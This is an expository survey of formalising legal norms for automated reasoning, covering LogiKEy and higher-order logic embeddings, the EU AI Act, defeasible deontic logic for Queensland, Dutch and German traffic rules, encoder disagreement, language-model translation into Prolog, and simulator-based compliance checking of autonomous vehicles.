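Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, carried out the proof itself in a proof assistant. The method defines the same logic in two ways. A deep embedding stores formulas as data and evaluates them with a separate function that follows the textbook definition clause by clause. A shallow embedding, the kind described above, treats a formula as a property of worlds. The proof assistant then shows, by induction on how a formula is built up, that the two versions always agree, and it completes every case automatically. The logic is propositional modal logic, which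 has "necessarily" but no obligations. In tests, the lightest shallow embedding gave the best automation, with the provers proving 36 of 38 valid statements and the model finder refuting all five invalid ones. With the deep embedding, the provers proved 33 of the valid statements.

Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL*, extended the method to quantifiers over individuals. The difficulty is that a formula has only countably many variables with which to name individuals, while a model may contain uncountably many individuals. They had the computer check a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which lets them replace any model with a countable one in which the same formulas are true. Both papers advance the logic layer, and neither deals with conditional obligations, but norms about particular drivers, vehicles and items of data need quantifiers.

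A faithful embedding also reproduces the faults of the logic. System E still lacks factual detachment after translation, and Kjos-Hanssen's explosion still occurs in the embedding of Carmo and Jones's logic. Faithfulness also does not ensure that the encoder wrote down the right norms. If the encoder forgets that a car may cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle, the provers will correctly derive the consequences of a rule that differs from the law.

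### Which tool answers which question

Most LogiKEy work uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which the user writes definitions and proofs and the program checks each step. Two of its tools, Sledgehammer and Nitpick, do most of the searching. Sledgehammer sends a statement, with axioms that look relevant, to several automatic provers. If one finds a proof, Sledgehammer returns the axioms used, and Isabelle tries to rebuild the proof with its own trusted methods. Nitpick looks for models among small finite situations, with perhaps two or three worlds. Leo-III, a separate automatic prover for higher-order logic, accepts dyadic deontic logic directly as input.

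Benzmüller and colleagues list six reasoning tasks and divide them between provers and model finders. Applied to the rules about white lines, they look like this:

| Task | Example | Kind of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance check | Does this overtaking manoeuvre accord with the rules? | Theorem prover |
| Non-compliance analysis | If not, what is the reason? | Model finder |
| Entailment check | Do the rules imply a duty to wait behind a moving lorry? | Theorem prover |
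| Non-entailment analysis | If not, in what situation do the rules hold without that duty? | Model finder |
| Consistency check | Can the rules on crossing and on stopping all hold together? | Model finder |
| Inconsistency analysis | If not, which smallest group of rules conflicts? | Theorem prover |

The output of both kinds of tool can help explain a result, but a driver would not yet accept it as an explanation. A proof lists the axioms it uses, and a countermodel is a concrete case that someone can inspect. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, which draws on three runs of a university course, reports that students often struggled to understand proofs they had found with Sledgehammer. The chapter presents its remarks about learning as impressions from small classes, not measured effects. Still, if students who chose a logic course find the output hard to follow, passengers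 will too. Nitpick prints its models as lists of function values, so the LogiKEy developers wrote a program that redraws them as diagrams of worlds and arrows.

### Three layers, and the way back

Each of LogiKEy's three layers (logics, ethico-legal theories and applications) has its own sequence of steps.

In the logic layer, the encoder chooses a logic and a semantics for it, and embeds them. A model finder then confirms that the definitions are consistent, and provers confirm that the textbook axioms follow from them. After the faithfulness proof, the encoder explores what else follows, such as whether a Chisholm-style set of norms still produces a contradiction, and runs any existing benchmarks.

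In the theory layer, the encoder chooses a body of norms and decides how much detail to keep. "The road is clear" could be a single atom or a statement about every vehicle within a certain distance. The encoder also lists the basic concepts, the quantifiers, and any references to time, belief or necessity, and picks a logic that can express them. The encoder then writes the theory in that logic, checking frequently that it is consistent, and compares what it implies with what the experts expected. The application layer puts the finished theory and its reasoner into a governor.

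If the result is unacceptable at any point, the encoder must revise earlier steps, including the choice of logic if necessary. In the data-protection example, the encoder had to reconsider the logic because standard deontic logic produced a duty to kill. The method has also had encouraging results outside law. The prover LEO-II, a predecessor of Leo-III, found a contradiction that nobody had noticed in the axioms of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

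An unwelcome result may mean that the logic is unsuitable, that the encoding is wrong, or that the norms really have that consequence. A philosopher who finds a contradiction in a theory can amend the theory, but someone encoding traffic regulations cannot amend the regulations. An encoder who keeps adjusting the logic until the unwelcome result disappears may be hiding a real defect in the law. Benzmüller and colleagues recommend a team of logicians, lawyers, ethicists and practitioners, which should help to tell these cases apart. They say that their method does not remove open texture. The team can use the tools to see what different readings of a vague term imply, but it has to choose the reading itself.

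The meaning of "application" has also become looser since 2020. In the original paper it means a working governor, but the teaching chapter counts a puzzle about two children who may be lying as an application because it applies a theory to a concrete case. None of the three examples below involves a machine that acts.

### Gewirth's argument for rights

The most ambitious theory that Benzmüller and colleagues report is the Principle of Generic Consistency, the conclusion of Gewirth's argument for rights. The main steps, told from the agent's point of view, are:

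1. I act voluntarily for some purpose. This is the premise.
2. The purpose is good, at least in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a claim right to them.
6. Every agent who acts for purposes has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

To encode the argument, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller had to combine several logics. For obligation, they used Carmo and Jones's logic, extended with quantifiers over both individuals and properties. Necessity and possibility have their own operators. For words such as "I" and "my", whose reference depends on the speaker, they used the philosopher David Kaplan's logic of demonstratives, in which a statement is true relative to a context. A claim right becomes an obligation on everyone else, so *a* has a right to well-being if it ought to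 be the case that nobody interferes with *a*'s well-being.

Isabelle/HOL verified the whole derivation. The formal steps correspond to Gewirth's own, and automatic provers filled in the detail between them. The provers also exposed some minor flaws in the argument, which the encoders repaired. This was the first computer check of the argument that did not simplify away its content.

It does not follow that everyone has these rights. Critics have long objected to the step from "I need this" to "others must not take it from me", and the formal proof uses extra axioms to make that step. One of them links whether I can have freedom and well-being to whether others interfere with them. Someone who rejects the conclusion can now point to the axiom they reject, which is progress in a decades-old dispute, but the prover cannot settle whether that axiom is true.

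Benzmüller and colleagues suggest that the principle could constrain an artificial agent whenever no more specific rule applies. That would take much more work, because "well-being" and "interferes with" are symbols constrained only by the theory's axioms. A governor would need some way to decide whether a particular action interferes with a particular person's well-being.

### Disputes over animals

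Norms can also come from past court decisions. Two computer scientists and a legal philosopher used LogiKEy to model how courts weigh competing values, and tested the model on two American property cases. In Pierson v. Post, from 1805, Post was chasing a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court gave the fox to Pierson. In Conti v. ASPCA, from 1974, a man had caught a parrot that had escaped from an animal welfare society, and the court let the society keep it.

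The model starts from four basic values: freedom, security, utility and equality. Legal principles combine these values. For example, "stability" combines security and utility, while "will", which protects individual choice, combines freedom and utility. A legal rule ranks one principle above another for a given kind of situation. In disputes over wild animals, stability for one party outweighs will for the other. This favours Pierson, who visibly possessed the fox, over Post, who had only shown that he wanted it.

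The team gave value conflicts their own predicate, which is true when all four basic values apply to the same party. This keeps the theory consistent and lets Nitpick display the situation in which the values conflict. If the team had treated conflicts as logical contradictions, a single conflict would have made everything provable. A governor that has to balance a resident's privacy against safety would need a similar way to represent conflicts.

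The project also shows how much of the work is revision. The team considered eight definitions of "outweighs", found that only four met its minimal conditions for combining principles, and chose among the candidates after extensive experiments in Isabelle. It developed its definition of what it means for a decision to promote a value through many rounds of testing on the animal cases themselves. This is a sensible way to build a theory, but it makes the cases weak evidence for the theory, because the courts had decided both of them decades earlier and the team could revise the definitions until they gave the right rulings. A stronger test would use cases that the team had not looked at while building the model.

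### The European AI Act

For a governor, the more pressing question is whether the method can handle a modern statute. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, went through the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and listed the kinds of expression that a formal version would have to capture. The analysis proposes a logic for each, but the experiments cover only some of them:

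| What the Act contains | Example | Proposed logic | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations, prohibitions, permissions | "shall", "shall not", "may" | Standard deontic logic | Worked on sample paragraphs |
| Contrary-to-duty obligations | A provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not conform | Carmo and Jones's logic, or system E | Worked on selected examples, with Carmo and Jones's logic |
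| Duties of particular agents | Importers and providers have different duties | A logic of agency | Partly worked |
| Beliefs | A provider "has reason to consider" that a system does not conform | Epistemic logic | Not tried |
| Time | An importer must verify a system before selling it | Tense logic | Not tried |
| Exceptions | Police may use live facial recognition only for listed purposes | Non-monotonic logic | Not tried |
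| Vague terms | "strictly necessary" | Fuzzy logic | Not tried |

The task is harder than even this table suggests, because the Act mixes these features within single sentences. For example, if a body that certifies AI systems no longer meets its requirements, the notifying authority must investigate without delay. That rule involves two agents, a change over time, a belief and a possible violation. Exceptions are another serious gap for anyone encoding traffic law.

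In one of the experiments that worked, Lawniczak encoded part of Article 5, which bans certain AI practices, and described an imaginary system that broke it. Sledgehammer proved that the ban applied. When the description left out some of the relevant facts, Nitpick produced a counterexample.

However, two of the encoded rules are narrower than the Act's. Article 5 bans harmful social scoring by anyone, but the encoded version applies only to systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. That restriction was in the European Commission's 2021 proposal but not in the final Act. The Act also bans manipulative systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, while the encoded rule covers only systems whose purpose is to do so. A company that ran its own social scoring scheme, or whose product manipulated people by accident, would therefore pass this compliance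 check.

A third discrepancy is in the contrary-to-duty example, where Lawniczak added a norm to obtain the usual four-part structure: a provider whose system conforms *must not* take corrective action. The Act contains no such ban, and Lawniczak notes that "need not" might be a better reading. A cautious provider who recalls a product that turns out to conform would violate the norm under the first reading but not the second.

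None of these discrepancies caused a test to fail, and none could have, because the tests compared the encoded rules with examples written in the same vocabulary. Someone had to read the encoding alongside the statute to find the errors. This matters little for a preliminary study, but anyone who builds a governor should budget for a lawyer to make that comparison clause by clause and repeat it whenever the law changes.

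Adding the duties of particular agents to Carmo and Jones's logic also caused technical trouble. Lawniczak tried two ways. With a separate obligation operator for each type of agent, Nitpick found models with up to two worlds, and contrary-to-duty obligations still worked. A single operator that takes the agent as an argument is more flexible, since it can express a duty that falls only on, say, large importers. But it handled contrary-to-duty obligations poorly, and Nitpick found no model with more than one world. Representing a violation requires at least two worlds, one where the agent fails in its duty and a better one where it doesn't.

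### When the tools return nothing

The standard objection to LogiKEy is that it uses higher-order logic, which is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every formula whether it is valid. Many specialists in knowledge representation prefer weaker languages for which such a program exists.

Benzmüller and colleagues reply that a powerful language does not make every problem in it hard. If a problem is decidable in the original logic, its translation can fall within a decidable part of higher-order logic, and the provers pass such problems on to specialised solvers. Their example is a formula of simple modal logic. System E's conditional obligation is also decidable in translation as long as the norms are propositional, because the translation needs only two variables for worlds, and first-order validity has been known since the 1970s to be decidable for formulas with two variables.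 Decidability is no longer guaranteed when the norms quantify over people, vehicles or items of data, as realistic ones usually do. For those norms, the reply rests on the case studies, in which the tools were usually fast enough.

Greater expressive power can also make proofs easier to find. The logician George Boolos described a short, valid argument whose proof, in the kind of first-order system that automatic provers use, would have more steps than anyone could write down in this universe. According to the teaching chapter, higher-order provers can finish the proof in milliseconds, but only after a person supplies one suitable definition. An encoder at a desk can add a definition, rephrase a question or wait, but a governor in a moving car cannot.

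In practice, undecidability leads to time-outs. A complete proof procedure will eventually find a proof of any valid statement, but it may run forever on an invalid one. A prover that has stopped after twenty seconds without finding a proof has therefore shown nothing either way. In the data-protection test, after switching to system E, Benzmüller and colleagues used Sledgehammer to look for a contradiction. The provers timed out, and a comment in the code records the answer to "Can Falsum be derived?" as "No". That answer is correct, but the evidence for it is the model of the norms that Nitpick had already found, rather than the time-out, because norms that have a model cannot contradict each other.

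The model finder Nitpick considers only finite models. If a logic requires every moment to have a later one and does not let time run in a circle, any model needs infinitely many moments, and Nitpick will never find one, however sound the norms are. Paul Meder ran into this problem in a master's thesis at the University of Luxembourg, when he embedded a logic that combines time with agency, meaning who sees to it that something happens. Lawniczak ran into it too, with a related logic for the AI Act. Sledgehammer proved most of the logic's axioms and Nitpick refuted none, but Nitpick could not find a model to confirm that the embedding was consistent, presumably because all the models are infinite. Benzmüller's 2025 paper calls developing tools that can find infinite models an important challenge. Such tools matter for governors because their norms are largely about which agent must do what,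 and by when.

A governor built on these tools therefore has to handle three outcomes. It may find a proof that the proposed action is forbidden, find a model in which the norms and facts hold and the action is not forbidden, or run out of time before finding either. If its designer has it allow every action it cannot prove forbidden, it will also allow actions whose checks time out.

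## Turning traffic law into executable rules

Researchers who encode traffic law often choose a less expressive language than higher-order logic, because a higher-order prover may never finish and a moving car needs an answer in time. One such language is defeasible deontic logic, which expresses law as if-then rules that stronger rules can override. Its proof conditions let a program either derive a conclusion or show, by checking the relevant rules, that it cannot be derived.

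### Queensland Road Rule 140

Rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake a vehicle unless two conditions hold: the driver has a clear view of any approaching traffic, and the driver can overtake safely. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, encode it in four steps:

1. Choose the atoms. The rule needs three, one for overtaking and one for each condition. Their names follow the wording of the law, as in `driver_CanSafelyOvertake_vehicle`. Call them *overtake*, *clear* and *safe* for short.
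2. Identify the norms. "Must not" signals a prohibition, written [F], and "unless" introduces a permission, written [P].
3. Find the if-then structure. The prohibition has no "if" part, so it always applies. The permission applies if both conditions hold.
4. Write the rules and the priority between them.

The result is three lines long:

- r140: ⇒ [F] *overtake*
- r140exc: *clear* & *safe* ⇒ [P] *overtake*
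- r140exc ≫ r140

The arrow ⇒ marks a rule that other rules can defeat, and ≫ means "overrides".

Suppose a car comes up behind a tractor on a long straight road, and its sensors supply the facts *clear* and *safe*. Both r140 and its exception apply, and their conclusions conflict. The exception is stronger, so the reasoner concludes that overtaking is permitted. When the road later climbs towards the crest of a hill, *clear* becomes false. The exception no longer applies, so r140 forbids overtaking.

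Suppose fog prevents the car from telling whether its view is clear. The exception applies only if the car has established that the view is clear, so overtaking is still forbidden. An encoder could instead have written a rule that forbids overtaking when the view is *not* clear. The two versions agree whenever the car knows whether its view is clear. In the fog, the second version does not forbid overtaking, because the car cannot establish that its view is obstructed.

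If the encoder omits the third line, which sets the priority, two rules with opposite conclusions apply to the car behind the tractor and there is no way to rank them. Defeasible deontic logic then draws neither conclusion, and the governor has to use whatever its designer chose for cases the rules do not decide.

### How one rule defeats another

The same procedure works for larger sets of rules. To derive a conclusion, the reasoner needs a rule for it whose conditions all hold. It must then discard every rule for the opposite conclusion, either because one of that rule's conditions fails or because a stronger applicable rule supports the original conclusion. Different supporting rules can defeat different opposing rules, so no single rule has to beat them all.

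Strict rules, such as the rule that a motorbike is a vehicle, have no exceptions. The language also has defeaters, which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. Bhuiyan, Governatori and others give an example in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). A motorbike may "edge filter", or ride past other traffic along the edge of the road. If the encoder makes the lack of the right licence a defeater, the reasoner will not conclude that a rider without that licence may edge filter, but it will not conclude that the rider is forbidden to do so either.

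The same chapter encodes Rule 141, on overtaking to the left of a vehicle, as one prohibition and seven permissions. One permission is narrower than the law. Paragraph (c) lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle on the left if it is safe to do so, but the encoded version reuses an atom from paragraph (a) and so also requires a marked lane. On a road without marked lanes, the code therefore gives a car no permission for a manoeuvre the law allows. The encoding of the AI Act has the same kind of discrepancy.

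### Duties that compensate for a violation

Defeasible deontic logic has its own operator for contrary-to-duty obligations, written ⊗. The rule ⇒ [O] *a* ⊗ *b* makes *a* obligatory, and if somebody violates that obligation, *b* becomes obligatory as compensation. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, illustrate this with Article 575 of the Italian criminal code, which punishes anyone who causes a person's death with at least 21 years in prison. One of their coders wrote:

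- ⇒ [O] ¬*death* ⊗ *basic punishment*
- *basic punishment* ⇒ *imprisonment* := 21 years

Two further rules replace the basic punishment with life imprisonment if the killer used poison or planned the crime. The article only sets out a punishment, so the coder had to add the duty not to kill.

Before moving along the chain from *a* to *b*, the reasoner must establish that *a* is obligatory and that *a* is false. Cristani and colleagues require positive evidence that *a* is false. They also mention a looser test that treats a failure to prove compliance as a violation. Under that test, a car that lost its record of following distances would count as having driven too close.

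The operator also handles the company that processed Peter's data unlawfully. Its duties become ⇒ [O] *lawful* ⊗ *erase* and *lawful* ⇒ [O] ¬*erase*. Given the fact ¬*lawful*, the first rule yields a duty to process lawfully and, because the company has violated that duty, a duty to erase. The second rule does not apply, because it requires *lawful* to be true as a fact. An encoder who wanted the mere duty to trigger it could write the condition as [O] *lawful*. The encoder can therefore choose between factual and deontic detachment, the issue that divides the logics of possible worlds, separately for each rule. The company gets an unconditional instruction to erase, and the broken duty stays on record. However, the logic has limited expressive power, because each conclusion is a single atom or its negation, with or without a deontic label. This is far too little for an argument such as Gewirth's.

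### What Dutch traffic law leaves open

Both conditions in Rule 140 have open texture, since a driver has to judge what counts as a clear view and when overtaking is safe. Traffic law as a whole is more precise. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken went through the Dutch rules and found that most are concrete, because drivers need clear rules to coordinate. For example, drivers at a junction give way to traffic from the right, those on unpaved roads give way to those on paved ones, and everyone gives way to trams. The rules also rarely refer to a driver's state of mind.

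A smaller number of rules are vague. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", may use the motorway shoulder only in an emergency and must not make unnecessary noise. The vaguest relevant rule is Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions, and it overrides the specific rules when following them would cause danger.

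Other provisions are clear to people but hard for a machine to apply. Drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty, and they must not cut across a military column or a motorised funeral procession. People can recognise these at a glance, but Prakken doubted that autonomous cars could. His evidence dates from about 2017, and machine perception has improved a great deal since.

Dutch law settles most conflicts between its own rules:

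- Instructions from police and other authorised officials override signs and rules.
- Traffic lights override signs about who gives way.
- Signs override general rules, and temporary signs override permanent ones.
- If speed limits conflict, the lowest one applies.

A statute outranks a lower regulation, and a specific rule overrides a general one. These two principles resolve most of the remaining conflicts, and courts settle the rest. For example, the ordinary priority rules conflicted with a rule that drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, must give way to everyone. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that the special-manoeuvre rule prevails.

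An encoder can write each of these priorities as a line with ≫, and Prakken considers this part of the problem essentially solved. He also describes an alternative that builds the exceptions into the rules. The duty to keep to the rightmost lane then applies only if there is no exception, and a separate list gives the exceptions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway or an officer who directs the car elsewhere. This form lets an engineer link a design feature, such as choosing the fastest lane in a jam, to a single rule without working through the whole hierarchy. Prakken suggests first encoding the law with its priorities, to stay close to the legal text, and then having a program convert it to the alternative form.

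### Guided or governed by rules

Prakken thinks that a car should be rule-guided rather than rule-governed. Its purpose is to get somewhere, and the law is only one influence on how it should do so, along with social convention and common sense, which sometimes override the law. His examples are a car that slightly exceeds the speed limit in a queue where everyone does, and a car that passes a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nothing is coming.

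The second example is weaker than it looks, because many legal systems allow that manoeuvre, and British law does so expressly. A car that seems to need permission to break the rule may only need a complete version of it. The speeding example is a real conflict, but regulators leave little room for Prakken's answer. Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, in the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, cite a United Nations regulation that requires an active automated lane-keeping system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it is in. Prakken notes that even a rule-guided car needs a model of what the law requires.

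Prakken compares three ways to make a car conform to traffic law. Under regimentation, engineers design the car so that it cannot misbehave, and they verify this before it goes on the road. This works less well in more complex environments, because nobody can predict every situation. Under the reasoning approach, the car stores the law and applies it while driving, as a governor would. Logic can handle the structure, exceptions and priorities of Dutch law, but it cannot interpret vague terms or recognise the need for an unwritten exception. Prakken also considers models of reasoning from past cases and finds them unsuitable. Many were designed for lawyers arguing opposite sides, and Dutch decisions on traffic liability are too few and too varied to guide a car's driving. Under the training approach, the car learns lawful behaviour from examples. This does not guarantee that it will obey the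 law, so engineers have to rely on testing.

Prakken argues that all three approaches need a formal version of traffic law, though he doesn't choose between them. Even engineers who only test a trained car must know which behaviour is correct, and that depends on how the rules interact. For vague terms such as "safe", he recommends that government and industry, perhaps with insurers, develop standards together. These standards only need to define behaviour that is certain to comply, even if they don't capture a term's full meaning.

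Driving cautiously is probably the most practical answer to open texture, but it has limits. Google once capped its cars at 25 mph in 35 mph zones, and Californian police stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a long queue behind it. Prakken says that in the Netherlands the car would have violated Article 5 by impeding traffic.

### Law that is not in the text

Even an exact translation of the written rules into logic can misstate the law. *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms and its Visualisation* (Sasdelli, Steffes et al., 2025) describes a case in which an object blocks a driverless car's lane on a German road with a solid centre line. One provision requires a driver who passes an obstacle to let oncoming traffic through first. Another forbids drivers from crossing or straddling a solid line. If someone encodes both provisions as written, the car will wait behind the object even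 when the road is otherwise empty.

German courts, by contrast, recognise an unwritten exception that lets a driver cross the line to pass an obstacle. The exception does not cover overtaking, and a vehicle stopped because of traffic does not count as an obstacle. The car therefore has to identify the object before it can determine whether it may cross.

Westhofen and colleagues met similar difficulties on a larger scale. With a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company, they identified more than 160 German rules that matter for motorway driving. They formalised 111 of these, 62% of them completely. Most of the rules they left out only define terms. The partly formalised rules were incomplete because they used terms that the team could not fully formalise. There were fewer than 60 such terms, out of more than 600, and about half of them were vague legal concepts.

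The team dealt with vague terms by writing each rule twice, once to detect clear compliance and once to detect clear violation. One rule says that a driver must "generally" keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. "Generally" allows exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or moving off after waiting in traffic, and nobody can list them all. A car outside a convoy clearly complies if it keeps the full distance. It clearly violates the rule if it is too close while travelling faster than 10 metres per second. A car creeping forward in a jam with a short gap falls into neither category. This approach reflects the rule's vagueness better than a single threshold, but a governor still has to act in the undecided cases.

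The underlying difficulty, which Westhofen and colleagues call the congruence problem, is getting the lawyer and the finished system to apply each word to the same things. Suppose a lawyer counts a tram as a vehicle, but an engineer trains the car's vision only on images of vehicles with ordinary wheels. Even with a perfectly encoded distance rule, the car would drive too close to trams. The team aims for systems that rarely judge a situation lawful when a legal expert would disagree, but does not expect complete congruence.

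### Different encoders, different code

Encoders also disagree with each other. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia encoded parts of the country's Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. They had already worked together on a project of this kind. In the first week they worked separately. At the start of the second week they spent two hours agreeing on key atoms, and then separately encoded other sections of the Act. The percentages below show how much any two of them had in common on average, before and after the researchers tidied up differences in naming and format:

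| | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared atoms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Shared atoms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Shared rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Shared rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

These figures overstate how much the coders disagreed about the law. The comparison matched text, so it counted "if A or B, then C" as different from the equivalent pair of rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". One coder treated "research or study" as a single atom, while another split it. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because there were only three people and the sections changed each week. But some real differences of interpretation remained after the tidying. The atom-naming patterns that Bhuiyan and colleagues use are partly a response to such variation.

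A better test gives every coder's rules the same facts and compares the verdicts. Cristani and colleagues came closer to this. They trained about 30 people, selected 14 who had coded a trial text correctly, and had each of them encode seven Italian legal texts. They ran the rules on short cases encoded by other participants. On average 6% of the results were wrong, and they conclude that legal coding is reliable. That conclusion is too generous, because the participants had passed a selection test and had corrected their work with each other's help before the cases were run. The researchers admit that their procedure biased the figure.

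In one of its cases, Mario poisons his brother Alberto after years of abuse. The encoded rules impose life imprisonment on two grounds, poisoning and premeditation. One participant argued that the abuse amounted to provocation, a mitigating circumstance that might offset the poisoning but probably not the premeditation. The participants reached contradictory conclusions, and rewording the atoms would not have reconciled them.

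Encoding took about four seconds per character, or two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. Encoding the test cases took about as long per character as encoding the law, which the researchers had not expected.

### Translation by language models

Work this slow is an obvious candidate for automation. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, published in September, used a language model to translate traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. A single prompt takes the model through four stages:

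1. It identifies who acts, what they do and how, under what conditions, and whether the rule obliges, forbids or permits this. It also lists exceptions and unstated background facts.
2. It describes the driving scene in plain language, including lanes and markings that the rule takes for granted.
3. It translates the description into logical predicates and explains the result.
4. It prints everything in a fixed format, with the Prolog code.

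One rule forbids drivers on a road with a solid white line from using the oncoming lane to overtake. The model also includes the facts that the road has two lanes carrying traffic in opposite directions and that the line separates them. Its code then forbids using the oncoming lane to overtake, but not overtaking in general.

The test set contained 20 rules about the solid white line, drawn from German court decisions. Human assessors counted a translation as correct if the code ran and was faithful to the rule. The four-stage prompt produced 15 correct translations. The same model produced 12 when it received 19 worked examples in ordinary English instead, and 11 when the examples and the rule were in a simplified, more logical English.

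This is weak evidence for the four-stage method. Compared with the examples in ordinary English, it corrected four rules and made one wrong, which could easily be due to chance. The method was also less automatic than it sounds, because the model received 60 predicates taken from existing hand-written translations, so people had already chosen much of the vocabulary. Somebody had also already extracted the input rules from court decisions, which is the step that the encoder of the German obstacle example got wrong.

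All three methods failed on a rule that forbids a driver to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line. They did not capture the causal link between the narrow lane and the ban. They also failed on two rules that don't directly tell a driver what to do. Under one, crossing the line does not violate the separate ban on overtaking. Under the other, a pedestrian may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane.

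The test used GPT-4.1, which is several generations behind the models available in late 2026, so the error rate is weak evidence of what current models can do. But some of the reported limits do not depend on the model. GPT-4.1 produced the predicate "safe distance" without a number because the law gives no number. It turned "stop until the light turns green" into a ban with no end, partly because plain Prolog has no operators for time. It also did not consistently rank conflicting norms, and Zin and colleagues suggest adding a defeasible layer for this.

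### Why a checked proof is not enough

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, but a checked proof about an encoded law does not show that the encoding is correct. From the text-only version of the German rules, an AI system could correctly prove that a car must wait behind a parked van. Specialists can usually read the formal statement of a theorem and agree that it means what they intended, and the hard part is proving it. Formalizing a statute is harder than proving things from it, because the original is not formal and people disagree about what it means.

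Proofs are still useful for questions entirely within the formal language. An AI system could prove that two encoders' versions give the same verdict in every situation, which would show how much of the Australian disagreement was only about wording. It could also prove that whenever two rules conflict, one has priority, or that an encoding gives the right verdict in every norm scenario in a library. Someone still has to decide what the right verdicts are. A language model given all the relevant case law could propose exceptions that the encoder missed, but a proof checker can't confirm these proposals because they are predictions of what a court would hold. For rules that robots take from social custom, there is usually no court that could settle the question.

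### What changes at a border

The right verdict also depends on where the car is. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design*, compare eight British and American rules for designers who want to adapt a British car for the American market. Six of them differ in instructive ways:

| Subject | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Must drive on the left | Must drive on the right |
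| Turning at a red light | Forbidden | Allowed, in the direction of the lane |
| Number plates | Required at front and rear | Required at the rear; front plate optional in some states |
| Headlights by day | Recommended | Mandatory in some states |
| Distance to the vehicle in front | Should be two seconds | Should suit speed and conditions |
| Minor damage in an accident | May be left to insurers | Must be reported to police above a set amount, such as $500 |

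Yu and colleagues label each rule with a number for its force, from 4 for duties and prohibitions down to 1 for permissions, and a second number for its country. If two rules conflict, the one with more force applies, or the target country's rule if their force is equal. A car adapted from British to American rules therefore drives on the right, but it still waits at red lights because the British prohibition outranks the American permission. This is lawful because drivers don't have to use a permission. Designers can also choose a broader policy: change as little as possible, adopt the target country's rules completely, or keep every requirement from both countries that does not conflict.

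This makes sense for someone comparing two designs, but it is a poor model of the law on the road, because British rules do not bind a car in Ohio. When a car crosses a border, its governor should switch to another set of rules rather than weigh the two sets against each other. Several of the American entries also vary by state, so the governor may have to switch at state lines too.

Adapting a system to another country's traffic law can require changing its atoms and priorities as well as its rules. The norm on daytime headlights keeps the same atom but changes in force, while the atom for following distance changes from a fixed number of seconds to a judgement about conditions. Bhuiyan and colleagues say that an earlier system for British and Singaporean rules would need new priorities in another country. Even an atom that looks universal may not carry over. The British exception for crossing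 a solid line applies to a stationary vehicle, but the German one does not cover a vehicle that has merely stopped because of traffic, so a car that relied on the British atom could cross the line illegally in Germany.

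## Checking a car's manoeuvres against the encoded rules

Queensland's Rule 140 bans unsafe overtaking. After the rule is encoded, a program must still work out whether the driver has a clear view and can overtake safely. Bhuiyan and colleagues built a system that does this for the state's overtaking rules and tested it in a driving simulator. It checks a manoeuvre after the car has completed it, so it does not yet govern how the car drives.

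### From simulator data to atoms

Every 0.05 seconds, the simulator records each vehicle's speed, position, heading and lane, along with details such as road markings and weather. The system stores these records in two ontologies, which are databases organised by concepts and the relations between them. One covers the car's behaviour and the other its surroundings, and together they have 63 classes and 96 properties. The researchers wrote 694 queries to extract facts from them.

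Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules*, work through an example in which the car overtakes a long vehicle on the right. At each time step, the system does the following:

1. It lists the atoms in the rules that govern the manoeuvre. Here, five rules supply 38 atoms.
2. It runs the queries for each atom on that step's data.
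3. It compares the answers with a condition that the researchers wrote for the atom, which settles whether the atom is true.
4. It passes the true atoms and the encoded rules to Turnip, a reasoner for defeasible deontic logic, which concludes that overtaking is forbidden or permitted.

A manoeuvre that lasts 11.1 seconds has 222 time steps, and the system counts it as legal only if there is no prohibition at any step. In one case study, the car fails at step 118, 5.9 seconds in, because it does not keep a safe distance from an approaching vehicle. That one step, a twentieth of a second, makes the whole manoeuvre illegal. This standard works in a simulator, where the data are exact. If real sensors wrongly triggered a prohibition in one step out of every thousand, independently each time, about a fifth of all lawful 222-step manoeuvres would fail. A system for the road would have to ignore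 very brief lapses, so somebody would have to set the maximum length of lapse to ignore.

Some atoms need only a simple query. For example, the published condition for "the driver is on a multi-lane road" is that the vehicle's lane number is greater than 1. This wrongly excludes a car in lane 1 of a three-lane road.

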